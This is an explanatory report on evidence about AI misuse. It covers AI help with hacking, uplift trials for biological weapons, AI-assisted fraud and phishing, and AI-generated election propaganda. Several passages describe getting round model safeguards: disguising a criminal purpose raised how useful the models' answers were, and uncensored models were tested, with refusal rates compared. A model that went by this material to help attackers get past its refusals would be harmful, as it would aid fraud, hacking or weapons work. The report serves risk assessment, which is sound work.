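Anyone who attacks through a company's service has to get past its safeguards, which AISI had disabled. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a whole attack needs many answers, and repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice and ban the account.

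Models also refuse more often when a request sounds malicious. When Lukošiūtė and Swanda stated the attacker's purpose openly, the three models complied 64 to 81% of the time, compared with at least 90% for neutral wording. Many of the neutral requests could have come from an honest system administrator, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to defenders.

An attacker must also want to use the model. The forum and account studies suggest that many criminals try AI and get little from it, while capable groups get more. Range results are relevant here mainly because they indicate how much a run costs and how much skill the user needs. A price of a few hundred dollars or less per run will not deter many gangs, and a model that needs little guidance could attract people who lack the patience to learn. However, a gang that already makes good money from stolen passwords has less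 reason to change its methods.

### Live defenders and a target worth attacking

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack takes 15 hours, and a company with a security team could interrupt it in that time. AISI hasn't shown how the Astra models fare against such a team, but Irregular's results suggest they could do poorly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, the skill an intruder needs to stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, even though the two models differed greatly on Zero Energy.

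Real defenders often miss intruders, however. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from the American cybersecurity agency CISA gained extensive control of the networks of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to give a rate, but the exercises show that an organisation with a security team may still fail to stop an attack.

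Finally, the attack has to make money. The models AISI tested succeeded when they gained control of the simulated research network. A criminal who gets that far still has to find something valuable, extort or sell it, and avoid arrest. But when attempts are cheap, attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail. Suppose each attempt costs $168 and only 1 in 100 works against real companies. The computing cost per success is then $16,800, which a gang could recover from a single modest ransom. At 1 in 1,000 it is $168,000, and many small targets would no longer be worth attacking. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because no cyber range measures the success rate against companies that actively defend themselves.

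### Whether defenders gain as much

The same models can help defenders, who have some advantages over attackers. Defenders have permission to examine their own systems, often have the source code, and can search repeatedly without fear of setting off an alarm. When a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the fix is protected. In arguing for Kimi's release, Moonshot said that open models would help teams audit old code that seldom gets a security review.

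There is some evidence that frontier models can help defend real systems. AISI used them to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, found some and became more secure as a result. The methods that took more human effort gave more useful results. According to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the British government has also begun trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, partly because tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

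After defenders find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Reinfeld (2026), in *Attackers Changed Their Cost Structure. Security Budgets Have Not*, argues that AI has sped up the development of attacks while patching still takes time. A published fix can also help attackers, as it did in the case Google described in November.

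Defenders can therefore patch faster and still become more exposed. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and a company needed 20 days to install it. The company was never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the company's to 10, the company is exposed for 8 days with each such fix. How often this happens depends on how fast organisations patch, and there is much less evidence about that than about what models can find.

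The problem is worst for machines that run factories and power plants, because their owners often can't stop them to install an update. *AI Attacks on OT*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises such owners, says many of these systems cannot meet a three-day patching deadline and recommends disconnecting them from the internet wherever possible. The consultancy cites CISA's view that the new agent frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics, so this old precaution should still work.

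Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall probably depends on timing. Kapoor and colleagues rated the danger from automated flaw-finding as low in 2024, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months suggests that those with access to closed models still have a head start. A software maker that uses those months to find and fix its worst flaws could end up safer. Its customers benefit only if they install the fixes before attackers have an equally good model, and the owner of an old industrial controller may not be able to install them at all.

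## Reading trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Analysts can study thousands of incidents and banned accounts for AI-assisted hacking, but they have almost no comparable evidence for biological weapons. The closest equivalent is a group of five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they don't show whether Claude's help would have made any difference. Analysts also can't infer much from the lack of attacks, because attacks were already very rare before language models existed.

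Researchers run trials to test whether a model makes people better at the kind of work an attacker would have to do. These trials don't show how many people want to carry out an attack, but they can measure the improvement, known as uplift, if the task is close enough to the real one.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use only the internet, and the other can use the internet and language models. The internet-only group is the baseline, and the difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be keener or more able than people who don't.

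Careful researchers also register the main outcome in advance, so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards, and hide from the graders which group produced each piece of work.

Participants in these trials write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work that calls for skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Most disagreements about the results concern how well these substitutes represent an attack.

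The first well-known trials, in early 2024, assessed written work. At RAND, an American research institute, small teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model, and the models made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, though people often cited them as reassurance. RAND's teams also lost time to refusals that a determined attacker might have got round.

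### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of laboratory work reported so far. It involved 153 novices, while earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they had eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts, where they could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

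The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The 77 in the model group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Before the random split, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The staff then set goals and supplied equipment but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to ask for.

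The five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials throughout. Hong and colleagues treated three of them as the core: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Their main outcome was success at all three, which 4 of 77 people achieved in the model group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The P value for this comparison was 0.76. If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the model group about 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05.

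| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.76** |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the model group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at that task, with a P value of 0.025. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a distinct skill. But if five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is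 about 23%. The result is more believable because the model group also grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

The main result depended on a handful of people. Fourteen participants produced the virus with models, and 9 did so without them. But only 4 of those 14 had also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 5 of the 9. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, also says that one or two lucky participants could swing the outcome.

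To see how far people got before they failed, Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. People had to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a small early lead carries through to the later steps. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. In a statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

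The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. A null result suits its members. But Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them, so it would have been hard to bias the result.

### What a trial of this size can detect

Hong and colleagues expected much higher success rates than they found. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The internet group's actual rate was about a third of the expected rate, so the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

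A short calculation shows how large. Suppose that models really did raise the success rate from 6.6% to 22%. The standard error, which measures how much luck typically moves the difference between the groups, would be:

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 77) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

By the usual two-sided standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 10.8 points here. The true difference would be 15.4 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The trial would therefore miss the effect only if chance lowered the measured difference by more than 0.84 standard errors, which happens about 20% of the time. This gives the trial about 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which is the level researchers commonly aim for.

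So the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if models more than tripled the success rate, to roughly 17 successful people out of 77. If models had doubled the rate to 13%, the same calculation gives a power of only 28%. Hong and colleagues report similar but slightly higher power, at 36% if models doubled the odds of success (a rate of about 12%) and 73% if models tripled them (about 17%).

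The trial would usually miss a doubling of the success rate, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect". The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models greatly reducing novices' success rate or more than doubling it, but they are evidence against a fivefold or tenfold increase.

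Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that models raise the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that models help at all was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than the outcome they had registered, but it is still the best single summary of the trial. Models probably helped a little, and an average improvement above 2.6-fold is unlikely.

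Confirming such a small effect on the whole sequence would take a far bigger trial. If models raised the completion rate by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.3%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Giving participants more time or easier tasks may work better, because more of them would succeed and a difference between the groups would be easier to detect.

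### Much larger gains on a screen

A result from the same month seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks.

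Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The share was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a big improvement, although novices with models were wrong more than four times out of five.

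On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Virologists who had the internet but no models scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so these results don't show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist.

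Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left participants to read the right source rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the help that models give novices may be in finding and selecting information, and the uplift depends on how good the alternative sources are. Some refusals and an incomplete set of instructions also made this result harder to interpret.

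Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. Novices sometimes overruled correct answers or failed to ask for the help they needed.

About 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The participants were working through test questions, which need not look malicious, and a person who doesn't mention a refusal may still have received one.

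Anthropic has run similar trials with trained biologists. It described one in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies a new model. The 33 participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Biologists with doctorates who used models scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, and the difference was significant. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

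*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the same system card, reports the results of a separate virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. A plan can earn about two-thirds of the points and still fail, because graders give credit for each correct part, while a real project needs every essential part to work. The fall in errors is still a warning, since a team with enough expertise might be able to find and fix the four or so that remain.

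### Why screen tasks and bench work diverge

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues, but better models don't explain the difference. Both studies gave participants models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks differed much more than the models did.

An expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and chosen the relevant facts, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to tell the model, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In the Active Site trial, models often recommended the wrong materials. The model group made its first requests for DNA assembly sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

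A lack of physical skill may also have held people back. Lab work relies on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by eye or keeping a sample free of contamination. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should be doing. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to rate them as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

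People have long argued that amateurs cannot make biological weapons because they lack tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak called this argument weak because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, and draw on their team's laboratory experience rather than an experiment. The Active Site trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group taught themselves.

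A closer look at the trial's records also weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main problem. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the DNA assembly task. This task begins with a design decision that participants can make entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 people in the model group had got the design right and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the practical work.

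The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested the correct materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made a final attempt with a design that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the lab work itself could be as high as 41%. Bad advice from models contributed to the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

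The 41% probably overestimates how many of the other participants would have succeeded with a workable design, because people who got the design right may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. Even at 41%, most people with a workable design failed. But if bad advice was part of the barrier, the barrier will shrink as models improve, whereas one due to hand skill alone might not. This makes the trial a poor guide to the models of late 2026, a limitation Hong and colleagues had warned about.

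Other recent evidence suggests that models still do worse at laboratory work than at examinations. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decisions. A one-sentence hint often helped, so the agents seem to have had relevant knowledge they failed to apply. However, a laboratory's choice isn't necessarily the only good one, and the test comes from a single company.

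In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, OpenAI gives a reason for the difficulty. Real laboratory evidence includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, while many tests use tidy charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers. Legitimate scientists seem to have had a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

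The evidence on design work is mixed. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported that AISI had found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. Rodriguez and colleagues' account of 2026 models is more worrying, but both could be right, because choosing the correct parts from a supplied set is easier than doing the whole design.

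### Whether to test novices or trained people

The Active Site trial tested people with almost no experience, and some biosecurity researchers think this was the wrong group. The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2 on average. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Experts could well have that large an advantage if novices almost always fail, but then a model that gave novices even a small chance of success could greatly increase the total risk.

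Critics reply that the people who have used biological and chemical weapons were rarely novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior government biodefence researcher. People like these need help with a few specific gaps in their knowledge, and they can tell good advice from bad.

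The critics also argue that experts will benefit first. By the time a model can guide a beginner through a whole project, it may have been helping trained people for years. In that case, a developer that waits for a trial to show that the model helps beginners would get its warning too late.

The trials give this argument some support but don't settle it. Experts gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, although neither gain was significant, and Anthropic's biologists clearly benefited when they wrote plans. But Zhang and colleagues found large gains among complete novices. Experts also have less to learn, so they will already know some of the information a model gives them. Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing experts doing written work with novices doing lab work, since both the people and the tasks differ.

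Testing experts in a laboratory would be more informative, but it is difficult. In an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the leaders of the Active Site trial explains that experts are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The work would also need stricter oversight. Experts vary so much that two small groups could differ by chance before the trial started. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in varying order, and compare each person's two results.

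People with a bachelor's degree in biology fall between the two extremes and may matter most. They know the basic techniques, could recognise many bad answers, and far outnumber virologists. A trial of graduates with a year or two of laboratory experience would avoid some of the problems of both populations.

### What developers now conclude

Anthropic has become more worried as its models have improved. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic treated the underlying model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the conclusion about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help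 well-resourced attackers.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different protections. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra filters for biology, chemistry and hacking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". This claim about marginal risk is much stronger than saying the model knows a lot of biology. It describes what the model could do for someone who got past the filters, not what an ordinary user will receive.

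The conclusion doesn't apply to every new model. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

These judgements and the Active Site result can both be right, because they concern different people and different models. Hong and colleagues measured how much 2025 models helped beginners, while Anthropic's strongest statement is about what a 2026 model could do for a well-resourced attacker. Anthropic may be right, but it is assessing its own product, and an outside laboratory trial of the same model would be stronger evidence than its judgement.

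### Getting trials to keep up with models

The Active Site trial surprised most of the experts who had predicted its outcome, and the METR essay reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. The trial's most lasting contribution may be a baseline for how many novices can do this work with only the internet, which researchers had disagreed about. They now have a figure for one set of tasks and can use it to judge how much a later result, such as a gain of 15 percentage points, would matter.

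The main difficulty is that such trials are slow. Developers may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial ran for eight weeks and took a team of four more than a year to set up and complete. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's essay proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. Money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million cost of one leading set of biology test questions.

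More trials would still leave doubts about how well the results apply to a real attack. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by letting participants practise the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But participants worked for only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had less reason to persist than a committed attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and METR's essay says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

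The essay also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and early versions block many harmless questions. A company that runs its own service can then tighten the filters if the next trial shows a greater risk. If the model is open-weight, a trial that finishes six months after release comes too late for the developer to do this.

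## Estimating harm from AI-assisted fraud, propaganda and sexual images

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to study substitutes for them, but fraud, political propaganda and sexual images made without consent are common, and large counts of all three are easy to find. It is much harder to estimate how much harm AI added, because all three existed long before language models.

### What the FBI's AI label records

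The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is a rare official source that separates AI-related losses from other losses. In 2025 the bureau's complaint centre received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with reported losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI, whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used AI or that it helped. The FBI acknowledges that this misses victims who did not recognise a chatbot or a cloned voice. The label could also include someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading platform" on which people wrote every message. Only 16 of about 3,600 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and those 16 reported no losses, but victims' complaints are weak evidence of how often ransomware gangs use AI.

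Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71% of the AI-related losses. Some better-known schemes accounted for much less. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Victims linked AI to $30 million of the $3 billion they lost this way. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, often with a cloned voice, cost a little over $5 million. The breakdown by crime type is incomplete, as it adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million.

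The average AI-related complaint reported a loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of this gap exists because investment scams, which cost victims about $118,500 on average, make up at least 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The gap is therefore not evidence that AI doubles the amount a fraudster takes.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses involving AI, but not for losses that AI caused, since many of the victims might have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use it.

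To estimate how much AI added to fraud losses, an analyst needs to know the true share of losses that involved AI and how much larger AI made them, and nobody knows either number. Online fraud cost victims $17.7 billion in 2025. If AI played a part in half of that and made those losses 10% larger than they would have been, it added about $0.8 billion. If it made them 50% larger, it added almost $3 billion.

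The trend in reported losses doesn't settle whether AI has increased fraud. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out, and then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. In dollars, though, the last two increases were the largest. The FBI first used its AI label in 2025, so it has no earlier figures to compare.

### Projections and vendors' counts

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte projected that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At a steady growth rate, losses would have reached about $22 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total for all internet crime. But only 4% of that total is labeled as AI-related, so the projection could be roughly right about the losses and wrong about their cause.

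Security firms' figures are often harder to use. Recorded Future's *Security Challenges Rise as QR Code and AI-Generated Phishing Proliferate* mentions a 1,265% rise in phishing "potentially linked to AI tools", but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. The two sources may be counting different things, such as emails sent and victims who complained. The word "potentially" also leaves open how much of the rise was due to AI. Adaptive Security, which sells protection against phishing, says that AI-generated attacks now make up the overwhelming majority of phishing emails. Even if this is true, people may not be losing more money than they did when criminals wrote the emails themselves.

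### Whether AI-written phishing works better

Experiments can help estimate the harm from AI-assisted fraud. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 people who had signed up at universities to receive what they thought was targeted marketing. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54% to click, as did emails that an AI tool had researched and written by itself. When people helped the AI, the rate was 56%.

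Since 54% is 4.5 times 12%, this experiment is probably the origin of Microsoft's figure that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing. But the human experts' emails also had 4.5 times the click rate of the ordinary emails. Both the experts' emails and the AI's were personalized. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between the AI and the experts could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

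*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that separates the effect of the writing from the effect of personal detail. It tested about 7,700 people at a university as part of the university's security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or a model had written them. Emails personalised by a model got clicks from 10.0%, and those personalised by a person got clicks from 24.2%.

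So AI did not improve the generic emails and was less than half as good as a person at personalising them. But the researchers deliberately kept the attack modest. They ran open-weight models on their own machines and started with only an email address, whereas Heiding and colleagues used stronger commercial models and knew each person's field of work.

AI's main advantage for fraudsters is its low cost. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalising an email with AI at $0.03. If a human fraudster earns $10 an hour and spends ten minutes on each email, a thousand emails cost about $1,670 and bring 242 clicks, or $6.90 a click. A thousand AI-personalised emails cost $30 and bring 100 clicks, or $0.30 a click. Criminals who could never have afforded to personalise emails for thousands of ordinary people can now do so. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large campaigns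 up to 50 times more profitable.

However, not every click leads to a loss, and defenders can use models too. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails in a larger test without flagging any legitimate ones. A filter that accurate would let through about 28 of the model's thousand emails, resulting in around three clicks instead of 100. Real attackers would adapt to the filter, so the actual number is likely to fall between the two.

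Other studies had similar results but used weaker measures. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that AI-written emails worked at least as well as human ones on roughly 9,000 university employees. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as slightly more realistic than real phishing emails, but people asked to judge an email read it differently from the emails in their own inbox.

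### What models tell a fraudster, and what they do for one

For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), AISI asked 14 models for help with romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts that followed a fraud from planning to expansion. One version of the prompts stated the criminal purpose, and another disguised it, for example as research for a security talk.

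Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first measured whether a criminal could use the material directly. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 (a refusal or generic information) and 5.6% scored at least 4 (ready to use). The second measured whether the answer improved on a web search, and 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Disguising the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second.

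Two uncensored models, which their makers had trained not to refuse requests, gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their answers. One was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, so weak safeguards mattered more than high capability. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* goes further, saying that ready-to-use answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The paper's own numbers don't seem to support this, because the two uncensored models gave only about 6% of all the answers and so can account for only about a quarter of the ready-to-use ones.

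Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give fraudsters "relatively minimal uplift" through information unless they work hard to get round the safeguards. This is a fair reading, with some limits. The researchers relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find instead of running the searches. They tested only text, and their newest models date from 2025. Most importantly, a romance scammer usually has a script already but lacks the time to talk to hundreds of people, in languages the scammer may not speak.

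Organised fraud seems to use AI to write and translate messages. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 who were asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. These interviews cover the organised crime that the forum study left out. They also suggest that automation is limited, because insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than fully automated conversations, and senior staff always handled the final request for money.

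The same researchers tested whether a model could replace the workers. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial shows that a model can sustain the friendly stage of the scam, but it is still unknown how much more money scammers would make by using one.

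### Propaganda: from content to votes

A count of AI content is an even weaker measure of harm from propaganda, because most people who see a false video don't change their vote. In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that AI would add little by producing more false content, because it was already plentiful and demand for it limits its spread. They thought more realistic fakes would also add little, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well. They also doubted that using AI to tailor messages to individuals would make misinformation much worse, because there was little evidence that political targeting has large effects.

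The elections of 2024 mostly fitted their view. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Both counts include only content that somebody recognized as AI-made, and neither measures effects on votes, but they are hard to reconcile with the flood of deepfakes that many people predicted.

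AI did help some propagandists produce more. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia that began rewriting articles with a language model in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The added output matters only if people visit the site.

Experiments with chatbot conversations are a stronger challenge to Simon and his co-authors, who wrote mainly about content that people look at. In a study published in *Nature* in late 2025, about 2,300 American voters talked to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies had found for political advertisements. A study in *Science* the same month tested 19 models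 on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference, as Simon and his co-authors would have expected. Training a model to persuade had a larger effect, but the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

The participants in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which few voters do. Suppose a campaign can get only 1% of 5 million voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot changes the votes of 2% of them. The campaign gains 1,000 votes. An advertisement that reaches 4 million people and changes just 0.05% of their votes gains 2,000.

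Fake accounts could get round this obstacle by joining existing conversations. In a study that ran into 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Their draft reported that the comments changed people's minds at least three times as often as human ones, though the forum attracts people who are willing to be persuaded. The researchers never formally published the results because users objected to the deception. Another group warned in *Science* in early 2026 that swarms of coordinated AI accounts could fake a public consensus, but this was a forecast rather than a measurement.

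### The 2026 midterms

AI content was far more common in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab reported that campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That implies only about $62,000 in 2024, so the multiple is large mostly because earlier spending was so low. The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put spending on ads for Congress and governorships at just under $3 billion by 9 August. The AI ads would be about 6% of that, and a smaller share of the final total.

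The project had also found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, according to *Fortune*, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it. Undisclosed videos aren't always deceptive. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, while others faked an opponent's speech. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a similar range, from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes, and notes that edited and out-of-context images appeared in elections before AI.

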